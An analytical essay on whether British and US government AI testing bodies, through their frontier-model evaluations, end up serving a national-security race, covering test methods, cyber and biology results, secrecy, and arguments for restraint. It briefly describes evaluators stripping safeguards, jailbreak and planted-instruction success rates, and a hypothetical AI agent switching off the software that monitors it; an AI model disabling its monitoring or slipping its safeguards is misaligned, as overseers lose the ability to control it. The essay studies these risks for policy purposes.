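# Whether government AI expertise built for safety testing ends up serving a national-security race

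## What government AI testing bodies do and what it would mean for them to serve a race

Government AI testing bodies examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023. The British AI Safety Institute (AISI) is now the AI Security Institute. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

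Both have built up staff, testing methods, computers, and access to models that the public cannot yet use. A state competing with another might find other uses for this capacity. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether it will end up serving a race for advantage or will make the security officials who draw on it more careful.

### Why two governments built them

Britain's first problem was a shortage of AI researchers in government. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a start-up team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the forerunner of the institute, reported that the department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher in June of that year. Developers ran most of the existing tests, and the Taskforce warned of companies "marking their own homework". Two months after the Taskforce's report, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety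 Institute* (2023) added that outsiders could not verify developers' results and that developers had no clear way to share information with government. DSIT also argued that only governments could test for dangers to national security, because these tests require very sensitive knowledge. The Taskforce had already put the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, on its advisory board alongside academics such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

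By July 2023 the United States had a standards agency with long experience of measurement and voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, but it had no institute to test those companies' models. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US centre the same week President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The centre would evaluate the most advanced models, develop standards for testing them and work with the British institute. Neither the US nor the British announcement created a licensing office. DSIT wrote that its institute would not be a regulator and would not declare any model safe, so developers still decide whether to release their models.

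### One evaluation, step by step

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities and safeguards before its developer releases it, and it begins with the developer's consent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute has no legal power to compel anyone to hand over a model. It relies on developers' goodwill, and they may not cooperate. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute, in what would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month. However, by December the institute had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to an OpenAI statement in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber.

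American access to models also depends on agreements with developers. The US centre announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Three more developers signed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

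The British institute, AISI, does much of its work before a model arrives because release dates leave little time. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how it designs its experiments and drafts the format of its report in advance. The institute also gives each developer and each exercise a code name and limits what its own staff can see.

The developer then gives the testers access to the model, usually more than a customer will ever get. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them. AISI asks for a "helpful only" version as well as the one meant for release, and for the ability to switch safeguards off and train the model further on chosen tasks. NIST reports that developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need this access because they can't learn from a refusal what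 the model could do for someone who got past it. People do get past refusals. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years and more than 30 systems, AISI says it found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested.

Evaluators now have to do some engineering to draw out what the model can do. The clearest record is US AISI and UK AISI (2024), which covers their late-2024 tests of o1, an OpenAI model that newer models have long since overtaken. Their software sent the model a task and a list of tools, the model replied with a command, and the software ran the command in a sealed virtual computer and returned the result so the model could choose its next step. Staff first tried this on a small development set of tasks and read the transcripts to find where the model had gone wrong for trivial reasons, such as a badly formatted command. They adjusted the prompts,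 ran the full set, fixed more faults on the development set and ran the full set again.

The full American cyber test consisted of 40 puzzles from public hacking competitions, in which the player must find a hidden string of text, or "flag", in a target system. Each model had ten attempts at each puzzle and up to 100 messages per attempt. o1 solved 45% of the puzzles at least once, and the best comparison model solved 35%. With 40 puzzles, the report's formula gives each score a standard error of about eight percentage points, so the ten-point gap is only suggestive.

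AISI aims to test models in stages, with only some models going through all of them. Automated tests would take a few days, and a worrying result would trigger one or two weeks of hands-on work. A large jump in capability could then lead to several more weeks of work with outside experts and human volunteers.

A raw score means little without a human comparison. The British institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the institute began building harder networks.

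In biology, evaluators compare models with people who have doctorates or equivalent experience, using the same open-ended questions. These experts score about 38% on the British set, and models passed them in 2024. Evaluators also measure "uplift", or how much a model improves on what a person could do without it. In one such study, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible procedure, compared with those who had only the internet (AISI gives a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9). This result covers writing a procedure, not carrying it out in a laboratory.

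The US centre turned to chemistry later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a 600-question test that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. The government chose the subject, and the questions are realistic and can be read as either innocent or harmful. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them, and the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

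In the last step, the testing bodies report their findings. The two bodies gave OpenAI their findings on o1 before its release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and the developer can then repair its safeguards. Government officials also receive the findings, and in the American case some of those officials help produce them. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA), the defence intelligence agency that collects foreign signals and protects government systems, read the o1 cyber transcripts and gave opinions on what the model could do in real operations. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The public sees only part of this work. The British institute keeps the details of its methods confidential, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), and it withheld its biology findings on o1.

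### Why a test for danger also measures power

On 1 December 2026 the British institute published its results on Zero Energy, a hardened network with no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards disabled, took over the target systems in every completed run. The newer model needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises on defence, issued guidance at the same time. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the guidance was to close off internet access that a system doesn't need, fix weaknesses within hours and take old machines offline.

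A defender learned something from that test because the evaluators had put a working attacker on the network. To find out whether a model can break in, evaluators have to remove its refusals, give it tools and fix whatever holds it back, which leaves them with a system that can break in. AISI concedes that evaluators' work might produce AI systems more dangerous than the ones they received, and that these systems would need protection to match.

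Researchers call abilities of this kind "dual use". A model that finds flaws in software helps intruders, but it also helps the company that wrote the software fix them before release. US AISI and UK AISI note that which side gains more depends partly on factors outside the model. One likely factor is how quickly organisations install fixes. Chemistry has the same problem, since one synthesis route can lead to a useful substance or a harmful one.

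The overlap has limits. Zero Energy had no security staff watching it, a fault in its router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended, and the institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A result like this shows an ability, but an intelligence agency would still have a good deal of work to do before using it against a real target.

### What would count as racing

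Racing here means developing or fielding AI mainly to get ahead of a rival, and giving up some safety to do so. A government that cuts its tests short because it fears a rival will deploy first is racing. An army that buys AI software to sort its spare parts is not, and neither is a government that spends heavily on AI for its hospitals. Motives are hard to observe from outside, so a loss of safety is often the better sign of racing.

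The largest form a race could take is a national AGI project, a state-led or state-controlled effort to build artificial general intelligence. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. People usually compare such a project to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

Serving national security covers much more than racing. The advice that followed the Zero Energy test served British security, but nothing in it puts Britain ahead of any other country. Other cases are less clear. One purpose NIST lists for its 2026 agreements is a clear understanding in government of "the state of international AI competition". That would be useful to a state that wants to race, and also to one that wants to find out whether its fear of falling behind has any basis.

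Redirection, meaning the use of testing capacity for another purpose, comes in four grades. For example, a country's institute might discover that a new model can take control of an electricity grid.

1. A changed mission. The minister tells the institute to drop its studies of bias and emotional dependence and to put cyberattacks and weapons first. The same staff go on testing models for the same developers, with a shorter list of worries.
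2. Findings shared with security agencies. The institute sends its transcripts of the grid attack to the country's signals intelligence agency, which warns the electricity companies. The agency now also knows how the attack works.
3. Authority or staff moved to security agencies. A new law lets the agency's director decide which models need testing, and a dozen of the institute's engineers go to work for the agency.
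4. Active use for military advantage or a national project. The agency takes the institute's attack software, with the unguarded model inside it, and turns it on a rival's grid. To field it first, the agency skips the tests for loss of control, meaning an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop or reverse. Or the government assigns the engineers to a national AGI project, with orders to finish before the rival does and to leave the safety checks for later.

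A testing body serves a race only when its expertise is actively used to gain an advantage over rival countries. A new mission, a shared transcript or a transferred engineer is relevant if it makes such use more likely, and it plausibly could. A body's mission determines which skills its staff develop. An agency that reads test transcripts learns what the models can do, and an agency with authority over testing can give orders that a standards body would have no reason to give. But a country could share its findings with its cyber defenders for decades without going further. Contact with an intelligence agency also does not by itself show that anything has changed, since GCHQ's director was advising the British effort before the institute existed.

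Some people fear that competition between states will turn safety testing toward national advantage, whatever its founders intended. Others think security officials will make better and more restrained decisions if they know first-hand what the models can do and how they can fail. A third group wants the state to use its expertise to stay ahead, because they see a rival's lead as the greater danger.

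## The case that safety testing is drawn into national-security competition

In the most plausible version of the case that safety testing will end up serving a race, nobody plans that outcome, and each step is one a conscientious official might take. A testing team finds that a model can break into computer networks, and an intelligence agency wants the model. Ministers see the result and decide that a rival must not develop that ability first. The team needs funding, which is easiest to get for security work. Officials then classify the team's reports, except for those that show the country's own models beating the rival's. As a result, people in government who already wanted to move faster have better evidence for doing so and face fewer critics.

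Five mechanisms drive this story, and some hold up better than others.

### From a test result to a demand for more

The first mechanism follows from the dual-use problem, because when a test finds an offensive capability, the state also learns of a tool it could use. This depends on some part of the state wanting such a tool, which is easy to accept in the American case because the NSA's work includes breaking into foreign networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, treats AI as a strategic asset as well as a means of attack.

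Claude Mythos Preview is the best example. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the US centre was testing the model and the NSA was using it, while the civilian agency that defends federal networks had no access. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organisations because of its offensive abilities. Axios found that most of them were scanning their own systems for weaknesses, but it was unclear how the NSA was using the model.

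A later Financial Times report, relayed in TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, described offensive use. Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to adapt the model, and a person close to the arrangement said it would help get into Chinese and Iranian networks. TechSpot describes the reasoning in terms of a race, in which an early advantage matters because rivals probably have similar systems. The NSA would not confirm the report, and nobody has established that the engineers took part in live operations.

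The role of the safety test is doubtful. Anthropic supplied the model and had already announced what it could do, and none of these reports credits the US centre with bringing it to the NSA's attention. The NSA also has many hackers who can try out a model themselves. Safety testing would play a larger role if government testers were the first to find an ability that the developer had missed.

Proof of what AI can do might also persuade officials that the prize is large and make them want to race. For example, an official who has read for years that AI might become dangerous learns that a model took over a hardened network for $168. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, predicts that the US government may seek more control over AI development as it comes to understand the national-security stakes. *Superintelligence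 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, and that officials who can't accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "this is powerful" to "we must have it first". The same test also shows how a rival could attack one's own networks, and an official might well conclude that the technology needs slowing down. Nor does wanting control necessarily mean wanting to race, because a government could take charge to restrain a reckless company. Both works are forecasts, and neither describes an actual official who wanted to go faster after reading an evaluation.

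### Budgets, secrecy and league tables

Testing bodies also need funding to survive, so a civilian body has a reason to take on a security mission if governments pay for security more readily than for studies of bias or emotional dependence. This strategy seems to have worked for the British institute. It has almost six times the funding of the US centre and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and it appears to have more influence across government. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025.

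The institute's mission narrowed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two changes of mandate in 15 months and argues that replacing "safety" with "security" in the institute's name removed civil-society concerns from its scope. Carvao (2025) similarly interprets the first American renaming as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

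A testing body's supporters, like its funders, can push it towards national-security competition. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the US centre continue its work and publish it where possible. One reason he gave was that the centre had shown the public how Chinese models compare with American ones, at a time when the US was fighting to keep its lead. If its supporters value it for those comparisons, the centre has a reason to produce more of them.

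The American centre adopted the security mission and got little for it, which counts against this mechanism. The centre's own mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, puts cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons first and promises work with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Yet the centre receives $10 million a year and had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House might bring more prominence and perhaps more money, but that is still a hope. A security mission doesn't guarantee protection, and two bodies are too few to show whether it helps.

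Secrecy matters because outsiders can object only to what they can see. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group concerned with rights and democratic values, makes the fullest argument about it. She criticizes Executive Order 14409, which tells the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber-defence agency to build a classified benchmark of cyber capability. A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify.

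Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that there is a reason to classify the benchmark, since a public one would show adversaries which exploits the government can detect. But she objects that nothing replaces public scrutiny. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives no role to Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, and leaves no route for freedom-of-information requests. Developers will presumably learn their own scores, but employees without a security clearance may not.

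Hickok contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and courts or journalists can eventually examine the records. The NSA will also help decide which outside organisations get early access to the most capable models, and she thinks an administration could use that power to favour some companies over others. She expects few foreign governments to trust an intelligence agency to certify AI systems, and thinks allies will look for other suppliers.

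Hickok focuses on accountability and says little about racing, but the argument bears on racing because the NSA both attacks and defends. When the NSA learns that a model can exploit a weakness, it might arrange a repair or save the weakness for its own use. An outsider who can't see the score, the threshold or the list of recipients can't tell which it did.

Institutes that do security work can still publish, but only as long as officials allow it. The British institute has about 100 employees, drawn partly from the intelligence agencies, and it works with those agencies while still publishing research, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Even *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the institute's accountability as adequate because of its published evaluations and open-source testing software. But in June 2026 the White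 House told the US centre to stop issuing public reports, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The administration had also not released its new testing framework a month after finalising it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Published evaluations can be used to show which country leads in AI, which is a different purpose from testing whether a model is dangerous. The US centre began publishing comparisons between countries after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI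 Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed up the result as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

NIST added new measures in later evaluations. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it combined many benchmarks into a single capability level, using a method adapted from exam statistics, to measure how far the model lagged. For Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, it plotted a "CCP alignment score", named after the Chinese Communist Party.

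At least one such comparison came out after the June order to stop publishing. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, roughly matched an OpenAI model from December 2025. The assessment also listed Z.ai's 2025 revenue ($105 million) and market value ($65 billion), which are more relevant to commercial rivalry than to danger.

These comparisons do contain real safety findings, though. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A company choosing a model should know this. *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, an opinion essay by Hartford, objects that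 the report contains no evidence of malicious code or back doors. He is right that a weak safeguard isn't sabotage, but it is still a real weakness. The comparisons could also cool a race if they showed a comfortable lead, though readers may disagree about whether six months is comfortable.

### Khlaaf and Myers West on lowered standards

A test might also serve a race by making a model look ready for military use when it isn't. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that this is happening. Khlaaf is a safety engineer, and both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

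Khlaaf and Myers West begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found the study of risk. They define risk tolerance as how much risk a society will put up with, and a risk threshold as the level above which someone must act. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of living. Engineers could estimate whether a plant would stay under such a limit, but Starr thought that in a democracy they should not be the ones to choose it. In the United States, that choice fell mainly to elected representatives and regulators, advised by experts, during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this shows a country can fear a rival and still keep its safety limits.

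Engineers turn these limits into requirements that a system can pass or fail. On one common scale, a protective system may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed at the lowest level, and no more than 0.01% at the highest. A "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

Nobody with democratic authority has set such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and organisations devoted to "AI safety" of setting looser standards of their own instead, a practice they call "safety revisionism". Part of this is redefining "safety" to mean that a model follows human intentions, or that its dangerous abilities don't spread. Google DeepMind uses a safety case to set a target, although safety cases traditionally show that a system meets one. Developers promise that their models won't cause a "catastrophe"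 without defining the word or giving a failure rate.

The danger is that an officer responsible for a military system may read these words in the old sense and think the model has passed, although nobody has tested it on the officer's task or in wartime conditions. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

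Fear of China then becomes a reason to skip the slower work. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defence. It took a general "capabilities" approach, and they say the British institute has taken a similar one. A unit for rapid experiments then replaced the task force. They also cite reports that Israeli forces in Gaza used such models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations when choosing targets, despite evidence that the models handled Arabic poorly. They argue that this haste could lose the United States its advantage, because unreliable models that are easy to attack would weaken the forces using them.

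They propose that civil society, legislatures and courts agree on how much risk from AI is acceptable, including how many deaths, and they concede that this could take years or decades. In the meantime, they say, armed forces should keep their existing standards and test each system for its intended use in realistic conditions. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf had already raised the same worry about the British institute, which was starting a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She welcomed the possibility that it would examine the risks of military AI, but warned that superficial checks could give these systems a "clean chit" before they were ready.

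The paper is most convincing on what a capability test can't show. An army can learn almost nothing from a score on 40 hacking puzzles about whether a targeting aid will fail once in ten uses or once in ten thousand. The paper is less convincing about who lowered the standards. The British government said from the start that its institute would not declare any model safe. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has asked for something close to what Khlaaf and Myers West want. Its *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) urges the US military and intelligence agencies to put AI models through their existing test programmes, with acceptable failure rates fixed in advance. Khlaaf herself pointed out, in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, that the Pentagon had cut its operational testing office in half, which suggests it hardly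 needs a new definition of "safety" to lower its standards.

Khlaaf and Myers West also treat many claims about dangerous capabilities as speculative. That position was easier to defend in April 2025 than after the British cyber tests of 2026. Their criticism about missing thresholds still holds, because a model that can take over a network may still be too unreliable for an army to depend on.

### Whether testing causes a race or is captured by one

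This worry has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that testing bodies make governments race more than they otherwise would. The weak version is that the race would happen anyway and testing bodies get pulled into it.

To support the strong claim, someone would need to trace a decision back to a test. An official would have to read an evaluation, order faster development or deployment, and accept weaker safeguards in exchange. The official would also have to be responding to the government's test, not to a developer's announcement of the same ability. Evidence that governments with testing bodies race harder than similar governments without them would also help, but few such bodies exist.

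The available evidence from the United States weighs against this case. Transformer reports that the US centre played only a minor part when the administration restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A body with so little influence is unlikely to have started a race. The British institute has more influence, so Britain would be a better place to look for evidence.

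Race arguments also come from many sources other than testing bodies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues against the idea that giving up regulation makes a country safer, cites versions of it in a speech by Vice President Vance, a Google submission to the US government and a report from the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank.

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject politicians' description of AI as a whole as an arms race because AI is a general-purpose technology with many uses, but they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. Cyber testing could contribute most directly to that military race.

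The weak claim needs less evidence. It requires only that competition come first, that this change what the testing body does, and that the change reduce safety. American evidence supports the first two conditions. The administration ordered the comparisons with China, and Lutnick presented the result as a victory. There is much less evidence that safety has suffered. Such evidence might be a schedule showing that the centre dropped tests for loss of control to make room for rankings, or proof that a testing team's attack software had been used in an offensive operation. Safety could also suffer through deference to industry, since critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit technology companies. If officials buried a warning to get an American model out before a Chinese one, that would count as racing even if no intelligence agency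 were involved.

The two claims lead to opposite advice about whether to close testing bodies. If these bodies cause the race, closing them would slow it. If they are only drawn into it, the race would continue without them, and government would lose some of the few people it has who can tell when a model is dangerous.

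## The case that informed security officials act with more restraint

Few people in government can tell when a model is dangerous, and some think this shortage makes governments reckless. Officials with no specialists to consult hear about AI from the companies that sell it and from colleagues who fear China, while good specialists would also tell them about its faults.

In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien argue for more government AI expertise. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published the piece in June 2026, on the day of Executive Order 14409. O'Brien writes that the US government lacks AI security specialists, which would hinder its response to a crisis. He wants a reserve corps of experts who already hold clearances, because hiring and security clearance "operate at the speed of bureaucracy, rather than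 at the speed of crises". He lists loss of control and biological threats as near-future risks to prepare for.

In that piece, the executive director of IAPS welcomes the order partly because it advances American leadership in AI, and none of the institute's staff argues that a better-informed government will race less. Showing that greater government capacity leads to restraint requires a further argument, and there are at least five.

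### Knowing how close a rival is

If officials tend to overestimate how close a rival is, a government that measures the gap should feel less pressure to cut its own tests short. The US centre already does some of this measuring when it tests Chinese models. The usual example of the mistake this might prevent is the belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union led the United States in missiles.

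The argument assumes that officials usually overestimate the threat and that they will believe the measurement. But an official who had assumed a two-year lead and learned that it was six months would probably want to go faster. Testers can also measure only the models they can get. O'Brien points out that companies use their most capable models internally first and may never release some of them. He is writing about developers who deal with the US government, but a Chinese laboratory could do the same, and even skilled testers couldn't measure a model it kept to itself.

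Expertise doesn't reliably make people less alarmed, either. Paul Nitze and former secretary of state Henry Kissinger had both spent decades on nuclear policy. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had been an assistant secretary of defense and chair of the National Intelligence Council, recalls warnings from both men in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011). In 1976, Nitze and the Committee on the Present Danger warned of American weakness when the country had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Three years later, Kissinger predicted that Soviet risk-taking "must exponentially increase", but Nye says the opposite happened.

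A better version of the argument is that officials have less reason to race if they understand that a lead may bring little advantage. In a 1946 book, the strategist Bernard Brodie and others concluded that having more atomic bombs than an enemy would not guarantee an advantage, and that a country needed instead to keep enough of them safe to strike back. According to Nye, the Cuban missile crisis supported this conclusion, since a few Soviet bombs deterred a far stronger United States. But the book came out before the hydrogen bomb and long-range missiles, and both arsenals grew enormously after these arrived. The equivalent insight for AI would be that a six-month lead brings no decisive advantage, and testers can't establish that just by measuring models.

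### Watching a model disobey

Suppose a defence official watches a test in which an AI agent, set to guard a network, switches off the software that monitors it. After seeing a system on her own side endanger the network it was supposed to protect, she may regard loss of control as a threat to the state itself rather than a speculative worry, and conclude that rushing makes it more likely.

O'Brien's remarks support part of this case. He warns that AI agents on federal networks and critical infrastructure would bring new risks of misalignment and loss of control, and that the research to solve these problems is unfinished. He counts defensive uses among the riskiest because they put AI close to critical systems.

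Nuclear history gives some reason to expect restraint from informed officials. According to Nye, American and Soviet officials learned separately, from false alarms and accidents, that their own command systems could fail and that a crisis could escalate. Those worries led the two governments to set up a hotline between their capitals and, in the early 1970s, to hold talks on accidents and on incidents at sea.

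However, they mostly learned not to use the weapons. Nikita Khrushchev recalled that when he became Soviet leader and learned the facts about nuclear power, he couldn't sleep for several days. He slept again once he was convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons". But he added, "all the same we must be prepared", and the Soviet Union went on building them.

This matters more for AI than it did for warheads. A warhead in storage is fairly safe, but a model might escape control while its makers are still training it or using it in-house. Officials would need to learn that building a system can be dangerous even if nobody plans to use it against an enemy. That is harder to learn, and an official who sees a model fail to follow instructions might treat it as a faulty product and ask for the next version.

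### Buying AI with and without experts

An army that tests a rifle and finds that it jams can refuse to buy it, and the same should be true of AI. Even a commander who doesn't worry about arms races has reason to reject a targeting aid that misreads Arabic. Khlaaf and Myers West, who distrust capability testing, still want armed forces to test each system for its intended use.

The buyer does need time to test. Under the executive order's voluntary framework, the government can examine a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. Theo Bearman of IAPS wants agencies to be able to use the full window. He says outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions because they had too little time. He also wants the framework to specify how companies will act on evaluators' findings. A buyer in a hurry can also ignore its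 own testers or, like the Pentagon, cut back their office.

Good testing can also lead to wider use of AI. IAPS's Christopher Covino argues that operators of critical infrastructure need to trust AI before they adopt it widely, and that only real-world testing and deployment can build that trust. He suggests the Department of Energy's national laboratories take the lead. A military buyer that followed this advice might end up using more AI than before, but it would still be showing restraint if it moved more slowly to get systems that work.

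A government without AI testers would probably still buy AI for its armed forces and depend on the seller to explain it. Even the NSA reportedly had help from Anthropic's engineers in adapting Claude Mythos Preview. An agency with less technical skill would have little chance of finding a model's faults by itself. Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS similarly says that a powerful model won't improve a hospital's security unless someone with technical skill helps fit it into the hospital's work.

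Sellers also have reasons not to disclose faults. Nye explains that companies have a financial incentive to hide computer security break-ins, because disclosure could damage confidence in their products and their share price. A state that relied on a vendor to both supply and evaluate a system might learn of a fault only when the system failed in use. This strengthens the case against closing the testing bodies.

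The case for restraint doesn't show that government experts will stay independent of AI companies. After the Second World War, American political leaders created the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress to keep nuclear technology under civilian control. Both had expertise, but Nye writes that commercial interests captured them over time, and that they came to care more about promoting nuclear power than regulating it. Both had been abolished by the end of the 1970s.

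Independence from vendors isn't a sufficient safeguard, either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes adding assessors who take no money from developers.

### Checking a rival's promises

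*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, explains that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same, because holding back alone could leave them at a disadvantage. In that situation, an official who favours restraint can offer sceptical colleagues only the rival's promise to hold back too.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. It examines three example policy goals and concludes that many of the ideal technical solutions aren't feasible yet. Countries can often compensate by giving each other more access, such as by allowing physical inspections of data centres.

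That conclusion affects the kind of staff a government needs. Inspections need people who can walk through a data centre and judge whether its owner is telling the truth, whereas a device that automatically reported what a chip had computed might need few people to run it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of verification and warns that researchers don't yet know how to combine checks so that they cover each other's weak points without creating new ones. Researchers have also studied few of the practical questions in detail, so it's hard to say how many inspectors an agreement would need or how to train them.

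How much testing bodies could contribute depends on what an agreement limits. If two countries banned models that can take over a well-defended network unaided, inspectors would need tests like the British institute's Zero Energy, and staff who could tell whether a model had failed because it lacked the ability or because someone had set it up badly. If the countries instead limited the computing power used to train models, inspectors would need to know about chips and data centres, and experience with hacking puzzles would help much less.

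The agencies with the most relevant skills may also be the least welcome as inspectors, since a rival would be very unlikely to want NSA staff in its data centres. A shared test of cyber abilities would also reveal which attacks each side can detect. A civilian body with fewer secrets to protect might therefore make a better inspector, as long as the rival believed it really was civilian.

Verification removes one obstacle to an agreement, but both governments still have to want one. Scher and Thiergart's own hopes rest on "significant political will". In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, the first effort at nuclear arms control, and the Soviet Union rejected it as a trick to preserve the American monopoly.

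### How experts change what states want

Political scientists' theories about when expert advice changes a state's policy help to show what the case for restraint depends on. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, Haas (1992) calls the relevant group an "epistemic community", a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical goal they think will improve human welfare.

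Haas describes how such a group gains influence. Leaders turn to specialists when they can't estimate a problem's consequences, or when success depends on what other states choose. The specialists give them facts about the problem and an interpretation of how it works. That interpretation may change what leaders think their own interests are. If the specialists then gain posts and authority inside the government, their views can become part of how the government operates, and may spread to other countries whose leaders listen to members of the same network.

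In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) applies this theory to nuclear weapons. He argues that an American epistemic community played a key part in creating the shared international understanding and practice of nuclear arms control. No leader had lived through a nuclear war, so their expectations of one came partly from experts' theories and abstract models. As Haas summarises the case, the experts framed the issues early and so influenced the later negotiations.

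Frontier AI seems to meet the first condition, since officials face great uncertainty and each government's best choice depends on what its rivals choose. It is less clear that government testers form an epistemic community. They increasingly share methods, but a tester who joined to prevent loss of control and one who came from an intelligence agency may want to use the same result for different purposes. In Haas's terms, they would share standards of evidence but not values or a goal.

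Haas's theory also gives no more reason to expect restraint than racing. If the experts who gain authority believe their country must stay ahead, they could build that belief into government as firmly as a belief in restraint. Haas warns that well-meaning experts can still cause serious unintended consequences, and cites a study of the "cult of the offensive", the faith in attack that helped to bring on the First World War.

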